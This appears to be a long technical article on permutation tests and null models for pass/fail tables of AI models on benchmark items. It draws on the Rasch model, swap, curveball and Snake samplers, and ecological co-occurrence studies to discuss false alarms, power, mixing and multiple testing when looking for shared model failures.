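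How the items are grouped can determine the result. In the four-by-four table, suppose that items 1 and 2 are about coding and items 3 and 4 are about law. Models A and B pass all the coding items and none of the law items, while C and D do the reverse. Shuffling each model's results within a task changes nothing, so there is only one possible table and p = 1. The two types of model differ only in their scores on each task, which this null holds fixed.

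Now suppose that items 1 and 3 are about coding and items 2 and 4 are about law. Each model passes one item of each kind, so its results can be arranged in 4 ways, giving 256 tables. The statistic reaches 4 in 12 of them, so p is about 0.047, and the tasks no longer explain the two types of model.

A restricted permutation is only valid if the results within a group would be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If a task contains both easy and hard items, shuffling within the task ignores that difference, and models will seem to share failures on the hard items. Smaller groups reduce this problem but leave less to shuffle, and with one item per group, the table can't change.

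### Do models know what they know?

Moran and Whiting (2026) applied several nulls to the same data in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They wanted to know whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only a general sense of which questions are hard. They asked 20 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question on six benchmarks, and recorded whether the models answered correctly. This produced one table of yes-or-no confidence judgements and another of passes and failures.

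Some models say yes much more often than others, so all of the nulls keep each model's share of yes answers:

| What the analyst shuffles across questions | What the shuffle keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's confidence judgements | How often each model says yes | Any agreement between models about particular questions |
| Confidence and correctness, separately for each model | How often each model says yes and how often it is right | The same agreement, and the link between a model's confidence and its own success |
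| Confidence and correctness, moved together for each model | The same rates, and the link between a model's confidence and its own success | Any connection between one model's results and another's |

The shuffle in the top row is the model-totals null applied to the confidence table. Moran and Whiting used it to test how far the models agree. They assumed that a model says yes when its hidden level of confidence is above its threshold and no otherwise, and estimated how these hidden levels correlate between models. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, one dimension accounted for 55% of the variation, far more than in the shuffled tables. This suggests that the models largely agree about which factual questions they can answer, but not that they are right. On the math and coding benchmarks, the correlations did not fit the assumed statistical model well, and Moran and Whiting treat those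 results as exploratory.

They then compared models in pairs to see whether the more confident model was also the one that succeeded. For each question, they took the difference between the two models' confidence and the difference between their results, and measured how well these differences matched across questions with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. A covariance shows what the nulls do to this comparison. Write c for a model's confidence and p for its result, each 0 or 1. Then

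cov(p_A − p_B, c_A − c_B) = [cov(p_A, c_A) + cov(p_B, c_B)] − [cov(p_A, c_B) + cov(p_B, c_A)].

The first bracket is large when each model's confidence predicts its own success. The second is large when it predicts the other model's success.

Shuffling confidence and correctness separately makes both bracketed terms zero on average. Compared with this null, the models showed a small but statistically significant amount of self-knowledge, with an average τ of 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.072 on MathBench, a set of competition math problems. An analyst who used only this null could report that models' confidence partly reflects their own strengths.

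Shuffling confidence and correctness together keeps the first bracket and removes the second. This null gave higher τ values than the real data on every benchmark except MathBench, so the second bracket must be large in the real data. For example, if both covariances in the first bracket were 0.05 and both in the second were 0.045, the real value would be 0.01, compared with 0 under the separate shuffle and 0.10 under the joint one. Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's confidence predicts another model's success about as well as its own.

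The small positive τ that remains could still reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from a difference in the models' overall accuracy and confidence. Suppose A is both more accurate and more confident than B, and they judge difficulty in exactly the same way. Both say yes to the easy questions and get them right, and both say no to the hard ones and get them wrong. On the questions in between, only A says yes and only A is right. Confidence then predicts which model will succeed, even though neither model has special knowledge of itself.

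The three shuffles can't rule this out because none of them keeps the difficulty of the questions. Moran and Whiting instead looked only at pairs of models with similar accuracy. As they required a closer match, the average τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench. Closer matching leaves fewer pairs, so a loss of significance alone would have been weak evidence, but the effect also shrank.

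On MathBench the effect survived, but almost entirely in pairs where developers had trained only one model to reason step by step. The median τ for these pairs was 0.129. The models' written explanations showed that the reasoning models were often solving the problem to decide whether they could solve it. Their confidence did carry information about their own performance, but that information came from attempting the question, and Moran and Whiting had set out to measure the information available without an attempt.

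## What does a test assume when it fixes both row and column totals?

Moran and Whiting's shuffles kept how often each AI model succeeded but not how hard each question was. The both-totals null keeps both, and treats every table with the same model totals and question totals as equally likely. This equal probability follows from a statistical model that psychometricians have used for exams since 1960.

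The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed this model for people taking tests. Applied to AI, it gives each AI model i an ability θ_i and each item j a difficulty β_j, and treats the results in different cells as independent. The log-odds of a pass are the ability minus the difficulty:

log [P(pass) / P(fail)] = θ_i − β_j.

### Why the totals are enough

Let x_ij be 1 if AI model i passes item j and 0 if it fails. The probability of that result is exp(x_ij(θ_i − β_j)) / (1 + exp(θ_i − β_j)). Multiplying over all the cells gives

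P(table) = exp(Σ_i r_i θ_i − Σ_j c_j β_j) / Π_ij (1 + exp(θ_i − β_j)),

where r_i is the total for AI model i and c_j is the total for item j. The denominator is the same for every table, and the numerator depends only on the totals. Two tables with the same totals are therefore equally likely, whatever the abilities and difficulties are.

For example, suppose a strong AI model passes an easy item with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.5, while a weak AI model passes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. These numbers fit the Rasch model, because the strong model's odds of passing are four times the weak model's on both items. The weak model is as likely to pass the hard item as the strong model is to fail the easy one, with probability 0.2 in each case. If each model passes exactly one item, and not the same one, the two possible outcomes are equally likely. The strong model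 passes the easy item and the weak model passes the hard one with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04.

The ecologists' null model, which fixes both row and column totals, therefore also provides an exact test of the Rasch model. "Exact" means that if the Rasch model is true, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for a table of any size, without estimating any ability or difficulty. *Exact Tests for the Rasch Model Via Sequential Importance Sampling* (Chen and Small, 2005) explains that Rasch proposed this test but never ran it because the calculation was too complicated. *Non-parametric goodness-of-fit tests for the Rasch model* (Ponocny, 2001) replaced the calculation with random tables, and Chen and Small found a faster way to generate them. Connor and Simberloff had arrived at the same set of tables in 1979 while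 studying birds.

The test also makes no assumption about how abilities are distributed. One company's AI models can all be strong, or all have nearly the same ability, without causing false alarms. The result depends on whether they do unusually well or badly on particular items.

### What a rejection means

Rejecting the null means that the Rasch model is wrong, and this can happen even if a single ability explains all the results. Some items may separate strong and weak AI models more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a slope λ_j:

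log [P(pass) / P(fail)] = λ_j (θ_i − β_j).

Under this model, tables with the same totals are no longer equally likely. For two AI models, A and B, the case where A passes only item 1 and B passes only item 2 is exp[(λ_1 − λ_2)(θ_A − θ_B)] times as likely as the reverse. If item 1 has a slope of 2, item 2 has a slope of 1, and A's ability exceeds B's by log 4 as in the example above, the ratio is 4. A test that fixes both totals will detect this departure from equal likelihood if the table is large enough, and a careless analyst could report it as a second ability.

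Guessing has a similar effect. The three-parameter model adds a minimum pass probability g_j for each item:

P(pass) = g_j + (1 − g_j) × (the two-parameter probability).

For a multiple-choice question with four options, g_j might be 0.25. In the earlier example, this raises the strong model's pass probabilities to 0.85 and 0.625 and the weak model's to 0.625 and 0.4. The case where the weak model passes only the hard item and the strong model passes only the easy one now has probability 0.048, against 0.035 for the reverse, because a weak model can pass a hard item by luck. The Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models are all one-skill nulls, since each explains the results with one ability per AI model.

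Duplicated items and a real second ability can also lead to rejection. To look for a particular cause, analysts choose a test statistic that is sensitive to it. The course handout *Testing the Rasch Model* (2010) describes several, given here in terms of AI models:

| Suspected problem | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| Two items are near-duplicates | Number of AI models with the same result on both |
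| Some items need a second ability | Variance of the AI models' subtotals on those items |
| Some items favor one group of AI models | Number of passes by that group on those items |
| Items have unequal slopes | Number of times an AI model passes a harder item but fails an easier one |

A significant result on one of these can have a cause other than the one listed beside it. For example, items with unusually steep slopes also spread out the subtotals, so they can look like a second ability.

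Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, applied a test that fixes both row and column totals to 316 people's answers to 24 yes-or-no questions about verbal aggression. The statistic measured how much better the Rasch model fitted when men and women had separate item difficulties, giving p = 0.03. This suggests that men and women with the same overall tendency toward aggression said yes to different questions. An evaluator could compare two companies' AI models in the same way.

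### What estimation costs

An evaluator who wants to rule out unequal slopes and guessing as explanations needs one of the wider one-skill nulls, but fixing the totals doesn't work for those nulls. With unequal slopes, the weighted total Σ_j λ_j x_ij summarizes an AI model's ability, and nobody knows the slopes λ_j in advance. Even with known slopes, different sets of passed items would usually have different weighted totals, so fixing the weighted total would fix the whole row. With guessing, there is generally no summary of ability shorter than the row itself.

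The usual alternative is the parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst estimates the parameters from the real table and then generates random tables from the fitted model. As Howes points out, the real table is not just another draw from that model, because the analyst chose the parameters to fit it. The test is therefore only approximate, and the approximation can be poor when there is little data per parameter. With 20 AI models, an analyst using the three-parameter model must estimate three parameters for each item from 20 pass-or-fail results. Adding items doesn't help, since each one adds three parameters.

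Refitting the model to every random table, so that they all get the same treatment as the real one, reduces the problem. Howes also describes two other methods. The first computes a p-value for every possible set of parameters and reports the largest, which is valid but slow and often has low power. The second, by Barber and Janson, adds noise to the estimate and then generates tables consistent with the noisy estimate. This restores some of the benefit of conditioning, and the false-alarm rate approaches the intended one as the data grow.

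A flexible model can also hide the structure the analyst is looking for. If a benchmark contains two near-duplicate items, a two-parameter fit tends to give both steep slopes, which account for part of the correlation between them.

### Generating the random tables

The both-totals null needs no estimates, but its random tables are hard to generate. Even a 12-by-12 table in which every total is 2 has about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ possible arrangements. The oldest practical method makes many small changes to the real table:

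1. Choose two AI models and two items at random.
2. If one of the AI models passes only the first item and the other passes only the second, swap their results on both items. This leaves every total unchanged.
3. Otherwise, leave the table as it is, but still count this as a step.
4. After a number of steps fixed in advance, record the table.

Many programs have got step 3 wrong by counting only successful swaps. Suppose three AI models have totals of 1, 2 and 1, and so do three items. There are five possible tables. In one of them, the middle AI model passes items 1 and 3 while the other two pass item 2, and 4 of the 9 possible choices in step 1 lead to a swap. In each of the other four tables, 3 of the 9 do. A program that counts only successful swaps visits tables in proportion to these numbers, so it produces the first table 25% of the time and each of the others 18.75% of the time. Counting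 failed attempts as well keeps the program longer at tables with fewer swaps, so every table comes up 20% of the time.

Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014) used these five tables to check their own method in *The Babe Ruth Algorithm*. They report that the swap method most ecologists used produced the first table too often, as it did tables with many checkerboards in general. This raises the number of checkerboards expected by chance, so a test is more likely to miss real avoidance between species. Ponocny's program also visited some tables more often than others, but it corrected for this when calculating the p-values, as Ponocny (2002) notes in *Errata for "Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Rasch Model"*.

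The program must also take enough steps for the table to forget where it started, which statisticians call mixing. In 1997 Kannan, Tetali and Vempala conjectured that the number of steps needed never grows faster than a polynomial in the size of the table. Fu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Spectral Gap for the Binary Fixed-Margin Swap Chain*, proved this with a proof that GPT-5.5 Pro generated and a computer has checked. For m AI models and n items, if the program also skips each step with probability one half, the following number of steps is always enough:

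[m(m − 1)/2] × [n(n − 1)/2] × [log(number of possible tables) + log(1/ε)],

where ε is the largest error allowed in any probability. For a 26-by-28 table with 2.7 × 10³⁹ arrangements and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 12 million steps, which is easy. For 100 AI models and 5,000 items, it could be as many as 2 × 10¹⁶, which is impractical. But the formula has to cover the worst cases, including tables where only one swap is possible, and most tables need far fewer steps. When every total is the same small number, for example, the steps needed grow only slightly faster than the number of rows, according to a result cited in *Mixing Times of Switch Chains via High-Dimensional Expansion* (2026).

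### Faster methods

Strona and colleagues' method, now usually called curveball, changes many cells at once. *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices* (Carstens and Kleer, 2017) gives an example that can be adapted to AI models. Suppose one model passes items 1, 2 and 6 and another passes items 1, 4 and 5. Both pass item 1 and both fail item 3, so those results stay the same. The method pools the other four items, randomly assigns two to the first model as passes, and assigns the remaining two to the second.

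Carstens and Kleer proved that, by a standard measure of mixing speed, curveball never needs more steps than swapping. In practice it often needs far fewer. On a half-full table with 100 rows and 100 columns, Strona and colleagues needed about 50,000 swaps to scramble the cells fully, but fewer than 200 curveball trades. Each trade takes longer than a swap, so curveball was only about twenty times faster overall.

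Godard and Neal's (2021) *fastball* makes each trade faster because it doesn't need to sort the lists afterward. They randomized a table of 102 US senators and 5,086 bills, which is about the shape of a large result matrix. Using the rule of thumb of five trades per row, they generated 164,710 tables in 11 minutes on an Apple M1 Max processor, while curveball took 27 minutes. At that speed per trade, 999 random versions of Luo and colleagues' matrix of 1,348 AI models and 5,761 items would take about a minute. AI models pass many more items than senators sponsor bills, but even if each trade took ten times as long, it would take under ten minutes. Curveball and fastball are therefore practical for thousands of items.

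Sequential importance sampling, the method Chen and Small used, builds each table from scratch. It fills one column at a time, using approximate probabilities and ensuring that the remaining columns can still meet the totals. Some tables are more likely to be generated than others, so the analyst weights each table by the inverse of its probability. The p-value is then the share of the total weight on tables whose statistic is at least as large as the observed table's. Because the tables are independent, the analyst doesn't have to check for mixing and can easily estimate the error. Harrison and Miller (2018), in *Importance sampling for weighted binary random matrices with specified margins*, extended the method to tables where some cells are more likely to hold a pass than the totals imply. An evaluator could use this to allow for items that were public before an AI model's training, if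 the size of the advantage were known.

*The Snake Algorithm* (Nie, Wang and Zhang, 2026) introduces the newest method, which starts at a random cell. From a pass, it moves along the row to a random failure, and from a failure it moves along the column to a random pass. Eventually the path returns to a row or column it has already visited and closes a loop. The algorithm then swaps passes and failures throughout the loop, which leaves every row and column total unchanged.

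Unlike a swap, a Snake step never fails. On tables with about 300 rows and columns, Snake flipped about 18 cells per step however full the table was. It changed nearly a thousand times as many cells per second as swapping when 1% of cells were 1s, but only about twice as many when half were. Its advantage over swapping will therefore be greatest on benchmarks that AI models almost always pass or almost always fail. On a sparse 1,000-by-1,000 table, Snake mixed more slowly than curveball by one measure and faster by two others.

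Nie and colleagues also compared Snake with importance sampling on two problems with known answers. In the larger problem, 1,000 students take a 1,000-item test, and every row and column total is 500. The chance that at least 256 of the first 500 students pass the first item is 0.2433. Snake estimated 0.2424 in about 3 minutes, and importance sampling estimated 0.2522 in 11. Both estimates matched the known answer within their margins of error. Snake took 50 million steps, but successive tables were so similar that its estimate was about as precise as one from 1,300 independent tables.

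### Checking the mixing

A common check is to plot the test statistic against the number of steps and see where it levels off. Strona and colleagues did this with the number of checkerboards in 295 ecological tables and found that 3 to 366 trades were enough, with an average of 24. An evaluator should use the statistic from the actual test, because some statistics level off sooner than others. Nie and colleagues tried a version of Snake that also exchanges pairs of rows, or pairs of columns, with equal totals. It moved 95% of the 1s to new cells in under a thousandth of a second, but took slightly longer than ordinary Snake to bring the average overlap between rows to its expected level. This is expected because exchanging two rows moves many 1s without changing how much the rows overlap.

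Evaluators can also try their program on a problem with a known answer, such as the five small tables or the exam with equal totals.

In 1989, Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed a way to run the test that gives a valid p-value even with poor mixing, and Howes explains why it works. The analyst starts from the real table and makes a fixed number of swap steps to reach a hub table, then makes many separate runs of the same length from the hub. If the null is true, the real table is related to the hub in the same way as the random ones are, because swapping works the same in both directions. With too few steps, all the tables will resemble the real one and the test will have little power, but it won't produce extra false alarms. The analyst should choose the number of steps by experimenting on a different table with the same totals, since tuning the test on the real one could undo this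 guarantee.

The more obvious approach is to start at the real table and record a new one every so often during a single long run. This can produce too many false positives, because the real table always comes first. A theorem by Chikina, Frieze and Pegden shows that reporting √(2p) instead of p corrects for this. The uncorrected p-value must then be 0.00125 or lower to pass the 0.05 threshold.

### Twenty-six mammals on twenty-eight mountain ranges

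*Exact Sampling and Counting for Fixed-Margin Matrices* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) describes a method for small tables that needs neither mixing nor weights. The method counts the ways to complete a table after each possible first row, chooses a first row in proportion to these counts, and does the same for the remaining rows. Treating columns with the same total as interchangeable greatly reduces the computation. The method is practical when a table has at most about 100 rows and columns combined, or when a larger table is very sparse, so it is too slow for most benchmarks.

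They used it to recheck a well-known result about 26 mammal species on 28 mountain ranges in the American Southwest. Patterson and Atmar had argued in 1986 that the species were nested, using a statistic that counts the cases where a species is missing from a range but lives on one with fewer species. A low count means strong nesting, and the real count was 63.

Patterson and Atmar made random tables that kept the number of species on each range. They chose species in proportion to how widespread they were, but did not fix each species' total. The average count in 1,000 such tables was 227.9 and the lowest was 180. From these counts they estimated a p-value of 9 × 10⁻²⁰.

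Miller and Harrison calculated that about 2.7 × 10³⁹ tables have the same totals as the real one. In a million exact samples, the average count was 80.7 with a standard deviation of 9.7, and the p-value was 0.0322. The result is still significant at the 0.05 level, but evidence that had looked overwhelming is now fairly weak.

The approximate null went wrong because it did not keep the species' totals even on average. The two most widespread species each live on 26 of the 28 ranges, but each accounts for only 26 of the 275 occurrences in the table. On a range with a single species, the approximate null gives each of them less than a one in ten chance of being there. Rare species end up on ranges with few species far more often than in reality, which creates many gaps. An evaluator who wants to show that weak AI models pass only items that stronger ones also pass would face the same problem.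 A null that lets strong models' totals fall would make almost any real table look remarkably orderly.

### Exact totals or average totals

Some null models preserve the totals on average. If an analyst fits the Rasch model by maximum likelihood, the fitted pass probabilities for each AI model add up to its observed total, and the same is true for each item. The analyst can then generate each cell independently using its fitted probability. This is much faster than generating tables that match the totals exactly, but the totals vary from one random table to the next.

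Variation in the totals can weaken a test. In the first section's example, two AI models each failed 20 of 100 equally hard items, and both failed the same 8. If every random table has exactly 20 failures per model, the models share 8 or more failures 1.8% of the time. If each model instead fails each item independently with probability 0.2, this happens 4.8% of the time, because both models sometimes fail more than 20 items and so overlap more.

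The previous section showed that exact totals fix the number of co-failures summed over all pairs of AI models. Keeping totals only on average still doesn't let an evaluator test for an overall excess of co-failures. Suppose 4 of 10 equally able AI models fail an item, which makes 6 co-failing pairs. If each fails independently with probability 0.4, the expected number across all 45 pairs is 45 × 0.16 = 7.2. For any fitted model that matches the item totals on average and treats cells as independent, the expected number is at least as high as the observed number, so there can never be an overall excess. To test for one, an evaluator needs information about item difficulty from outside the table.

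Shortcuts for estimating the probability that an AI model passes an item can also give impossible values. One shortcut multiplies the AI model's total by the item's total and divides by the number of passes in the table. Suppose 10 AI models each take 100 items and together pass half of the 1,000 attempts. For an AI model that passes 90 items and an item that 9 AI models pass, the formula gives 90 × 9/500 = 1.62. *backbone* (2019), which describes software for analyzing such tables, warns that a popular shortcut can produce values above 1 and that users often lower these to 1. The expected row and column totals then no longer match the observed ones.

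### Missing cells and repeated runs

Real result matrices often have gaps because a run crashed or an evaluator tested some AI models on only part of a benchmark. Filling these gaps with failures would make two AI models that skipped the same items seem to share a weakness. If the reason for a gap has nothing to do with whether the AI model would have passed, the Rasch argument still holds for the remaining cells, so the analyst can compute the totals from those cells and randomize only them. It is usually better to count a timeout on a hard problem as a failure, because the timeout is a sign of difficulty.

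Carstens and Kleer define versions of the swap and curveball methods that leave chosen cells unchanged. But when cells are missing, swaps may not reach every possible table. Suppose three AI models attempt three items, each model is missing its result for a different item, and every row and column total is 1. Two tables are possible, but neither allows a swap because every swap would need a missing cell. Nie and colleagues describe this problem for tables with a missing diagonal, where the sampler also needs moves that change six cells at once. Importance sampling can also exclude cells, although Harrison and Miller warn that it tends to perform poorly when many cells are excluded.

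If an evaluator runs each AI model five times and enters each run as a separate row, the test will probably reject the null because each model's five rows will be so alike, as happens with fine-tuned copies of one AI model.

Putting the number of successes out of five in each cell doesn't solve this, and it also changes the null, because tables of counts with the same totals are not equally likely even if every run follows the Rasch model independently. There are 10 ways to succeed on 3 runs out of 5 but only 1 way to succeed on all 5. With two AI models and two items, a table with counts of 3 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row is therefore 10,000 times as likely as one with 5 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 5 in the bottom row.

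The simplest solution is to test a table made from one run per AI model, chosen in advance, and use the other runs to see how much the result changes. If individual runs follow the Rasch model, so does this table. A majority vote over several runs is less noisy, but the votes generally don't follow the Rasch model even when the runs do, so the test would no longer be exact.

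## How often does each null model raise a false alarm or miss real structure?

If the Rasch model is true, a test that fixes both sets of totals raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Real results rarely follow the Rasch model exactly, so analysts also make artificial tables, some with structure and some without, and count how often each test gives the wrong answer.

### Nine nulls on random tables

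Gotelli ran the best-known experiment of this kind as part of the study of nine nulls. It started from the table of West Indies finches, which records 55 occurrences. Gotelli made 100 random tables with each of four recipes:

1. Scatter the 55 occurrences over the whole table.
2. Keep each species' total and treat the islands as equal.
3. Keep each species' total and favor islands in proportion to the number of finch species they hold.
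4. Keep each species' total and favor islands in proportion to the logarithm of their area.

No species affects another in any of these recipes. Gotelli tested every table with each null and four statistics, which were the C-score, the number of species pairs that never share an island, the number of different species combinations found on the islands, and the variance ratio. The variance ratio is the variance of the island totals divided by the sum of the species' own variances. It is about 1 when species settle independently on equal islands, and higher when they tend to occur together.

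A result counted as significant if it fell in the top 5% or the bottom 5%, so a well-behaved test should reject about 10% of these tables. The actual rejection rates were:

| Null | Pairs that never meet | C-score | Variance ratio | Species combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM1 | 72% | 76% | 14% | 34% |
| SIM2 (model-totals null) | 7% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| SIM3 (item-totals null) | 77% | 77% | 77% | 49% |
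| SIM4 | 16% | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| SIM5 | 74% | 76% | 62% | 16% |
| SIM6 | 89% | 73% | 12% | 11% |
| SIM7 | 77% | 73% | 12% | 11% |
| SIM8 | 91% | 56% | 8% | 6% |
| SIM9 (both-totals null) | 8% | 10% | cannot vary | 1% |

Averaged over the statistics, the rate was 6% for SIM2 and SIM9, 14% for SIM4, and between 40% and 70% for the other six.

SIM4, one of the three nulls that fix the species' totals, rejected 27% of random tables when paired with the C-score. Gotelli's abstract is therefore wrong to describe all three as "invulnerable" to false alarms, though Gotelli warns against this pairing later in the paper.

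The likely cause is that SIM4 includes chance variation twice. Even if the islands are equal, their totals will differ by chance, and SIM4 uses those totals as if the differences were real. It then adds new random variation, so the island totals in its tables vary about twice as much as they should. This concentrates species on a few islands and lowers the expected C-score, which makes an ordinary table look as if species avoid each other. For an evaluator, the same error would make the expected number of co-failures too high and could hide a shared flaw.

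These rates help sort out the contradictory finch results. The finches' excess of pairs that never met is very weak evidence of structure, because the six nulls that produced it reject 72% to 91% of random tables on that statistic. Their high C-score is more credible because it was also significant under SIM2 and SIM9. The islands also held only 10 different combinations of finches, compared with an expected 15 to 19, and the difference was significant under all nine nulls. The ants' high C-score under SIM4 was probably a false alarm, since p was 0.20 under SIM9.

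### Who makes the random tables?

Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, argue that experiments like this measure a test's power, not its Type I error rate. A Type I error means rejecting a null model that is true. If someone generates a table with a recipe other than the null model's, the null model is false for that table and rejecting it is correct. The rejection rate therefore measures how often the test can tell the two recipes apart.

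They also argue that the method is circular. The null that most resembles the recipe will reject least often and so appear best. Ecologists who trust the recipe should use it as their null model, and those who don't have no reason to judge other nulls by it.

Gotelli's first recipe for generating tables is SIM1 itself, so SIM1 should reject only about 10% of those tables. Its average rejection rate with the C-score was 76%, so it must have rejected about 98% of the tables from the other three recipes. If Gotelli had used only the first recipe, SIM1 would have looked excellent. Three of the four recipes keep the species' totals, which favors null models that do the same.

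Fixing more totals protects against false alarms in a wider range of unstructured tables, and this reason to prefer fixed totals doesn't depend on the choice of recipe. If the recipe scatters passes at random over the whole table, all tables with the same totals are equally likely, so the both-totals null is exactly right. The same is true if the recipe treats only the models or only the items as equal, or follows the Rasch model. SIM1 is right only if the recipe scatters passes at random over the whole table.

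Molina and Stone's terminology is correct, but an evaluator still needs to know how often a test will lead to a false claim of a shared flaw. That rate depends on the null, the statistic and the process that produced the data, so no null has a single false-alarm rate.

They also point out that choosing the test with the fewest rejections favors a test that never rejects and so can't detect anything.

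### Can column totals be ignored?

SIM2 ignores the island totals but did about as well as SIM9, which fixes them. Gotelli therefore called the results "surprisingly insensitive to variation in column totals" and advised deciding case by case how to treat the sites.

The finches are a weak test of this because their islands hardly differ. Each island has between 1 and 7 of the 17 species, and the table's variance ratio is 1.23, which is not significantly higher than SIM2 predicts. Benchmark items, however, can range from trivial to impossible. In the first section's 100-item example, a test that ignored item difficulty reported a shared flaw between two models 61% of the time because of difficulty alone. A table of 17 such models would have a variance ratio of about 5. An evaluator therefore needs a specific reason to treat items as equally hard.

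### How much noise hides a pattern?

To measure how often the tests miss real structure, Gotelli used an artificial table by Diamond and Gilpin with 20 species and 20 sites, in which 100 of the 190 pairs of species never share a site. Almost every test detected this pattern with p below 0.001, so Gotelli gradually weakened it to see how the tests differed. At each step, a program swapped the contents of two random cells in every row and ran all the tests again, until it had made 20 swaps per row and the original order was gone. Gotelli repeated this five times and averaged the p-values.

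A good test should keep rejecting the null model until about half the table is random, and then stop. A test that stops rejecting when only a little of the table is random will miss real patterns in noisy data, and one that still rejects when the whole table is random is raising false alarms.

The number of pairs that never meet did badly because moving a single species can break a perfect checkerboard. The C-score with both totals fixed did best and stayed significant until about half the cells had moved. This is good evidence against the complaint that fixing both totals leaves a test with no power.

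But the planted pattern involved more than half of all pairs, whereas an evaluator may be looking for a flaw that only two models share. An average p-value over five runs also does not measure power.

Power also depends on whether the statistic matches the pattern. Gotelli shuffled the finch table 10,000 times with both totals fixed and kept the version with the most pairs that never met. It had 98 such pairs, compared with an average of about 90, but its C-score was slightly below average (p = 0.67). The version with the highest C-score had only 86 pairs that never met. A test based on either statistic would have missed the table that was most extreme on the other.

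### False alarms with both totals fixed

Later studies found conditions in which even the both-totals null rejects too often. In 2007, Ulrich and Gotelli, in *Disentangling community patterns of nestedness and species co-occurrence*, simulated animals arriving at random from a pool in which some species were much more common than others. They kept drawing animals for each site until it had a preset number of species. Under the both-totals null, the C-score was significantly high in 44 of 400 tables (11%), although only 2.5% should have been by chance. A null that ignored both sets of totals gave a significantly low C-score for 392 of the 400, as if the species sought each other out.

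The rate for the both-totals null was 5.8% in tables with fewer than 2,500 cells and 20.2% in larger ones. It was also about 24% in tables more than half full.

These tables don't follow the Rasch model, which probably explains both results. Suppose a simulation sends an average of 4 animals of a common species to a rich site and 2 to a poor one, and half as many of a rare species to each. If each species ends up on only one site, and the two are on different sites, the common species is 2.3 times as likely to be on the rich site as on the poor one. Under the Rasch model, both arrangements would be equally likely. With a tenth as many animals, the ratio falls to about 1.06, so sparse tables come much closer to the Rasch model. Larger tables make any departure easier to detect.

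Large benchmarks with high pass rates may have the same problem. For example, if an item counts as passed when any of several attempts succeeds, the results generally no longer follow the Rasch model, as with a majority vote.

Ulrich and Gotelli (2013), in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, tested more recipes. In one set of 100 random tables, species differed greatly in how common they were but sites were roughly equal. The test using the both-totals null and the C-score flagged 34 of these tables as non-random, 22 for a high score and 12 for a low one, when about 5 would be expected by chance. When sites also differed greatly, it flagged only 6 of 100.

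They also showed that a single table can test positive for seemingly opposite patterns. In one example with ten species and eight sites, half the species live only on odd-numbered sites and the other half only on even-numbered ones. The table's C-score was 0.317, well above the 95% range of 0.189 to 0.208 in random tables, so the species seem to avoid each other. A measure of how often two species share the same two sites was 0.095, above a range of 0.031 to 0.040, so they also seem to seek each other out.

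Both results describe the same two groups of species. Species in the same group always occur together and never occur with species from the other group. Because the totals fix the sum of shared sites over all pairs, if some pairs share fewer sites than expected, others must share more. If an evaluator finds that some pairs of models fail together unusually often and others unusually rarely, both findings may reflect the same pattern.

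The study's abstract says that a table can be "simultaneously aggregated, segregated or nested". The example above was not nested, but of 241 artificial tables in the study that one measure classed as nested, the C-score also classed 208 as showing avoidance. Of 471 real ecological tables, 65 showed both significant avoidance and significant sharing.

### Small tables

Lavender, Schamp and Lamb (2016), in *The Influence of Matrix Size on Statistical Properties of Co-Occurrence*, tested 4.62 million random tables with 3 to 50 species and 3 to 150 sites. They used the C-score and a null model that fixed both row and column totals. The false-alarm rate was either 10% to 20% or mostly below 5%, depending on how they treated ties.

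Ties matter because small tables have few possible arrangements. In the earlier four-by-four example, the p-value of 0.20 came entirely from ties. Leaving them out would give p = 0 and a false alarm rate of 20%. The Monte Carlo formula in the first section counts ties, so it avoids this problem.

Lavender and colleagues recommend "exclusive" p-values, the stricter of their rules for handling ties. A test is stricter when ties count against the claim, so they were probably calculating the share of random tables below the real one, where leaving out ties makes it harder to reject the null model. An evaluator who adopts "exclusive" p-values without checking the calculation could end up with the wrong rule.

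To measure how often the test missed real structure, they also planted a pattern in each table by shuffling it 10,000 times and keeping the version with the highest C-score. With the lenient rule, the test detected at least 95% of these patterns when there were fewer than 13 sites, but only 50% when there were 50 sites. Detection fell because larger tables have far more possible arrangements, so the best of 10,000 shuffles was further from the strongest possible pattern. With a million shuffles, the miss rate fell.

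Lavender and colleagues advise against using these tests with fewer than ten species, which for an evaluator would mean fewer than ten models. The patterns they planted involved every species, so ten models may be too few to detect a flaw that only some of them share.

### Testing every pair

Suppose an evaluator tests every pair among 72 models for excess co-failure. There are 72 × 71/2 = 2,556 pairs, so about 128 will pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. If five pairs share a flaw and the test finds all of them, about 96% of the reported pairs will be false alarms.

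The Bonferroni correction from the first section lowers the threshold to 0.05/2,556, or about 0.00002, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The evaluator needs at least 51,119 random tables to get a p-value that low.

A correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported pairs. It ranks the r p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most

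0.05 × k / [r × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/r)].

It then reports the first k pairs. For 2,556 pairs, the sum in brackets is about 8.4. The rule is therefore more lenient than Bonferroni's if at least nine pairs have very small p-values, but stricter if only one does.

Gotelli and Ulrich (2009), in *The empirical Bayes approach as a tool to identify non-random species associations*, compared several corrections on random tables with both totals fixed. Without a correction, about 4% of pairs were significant. With their version of Benjamini and Yekutieli's rule, 1.0% to 1.7% still were. That is far too many, because the rule should find no significant pairs in at least 95% of random tables. The formula in their paper ranks the p-values from largest to smallest, which would give the smallest a threshold of about 0.006 instead of a few millionths. If their program did the same, that would explain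 the excess.

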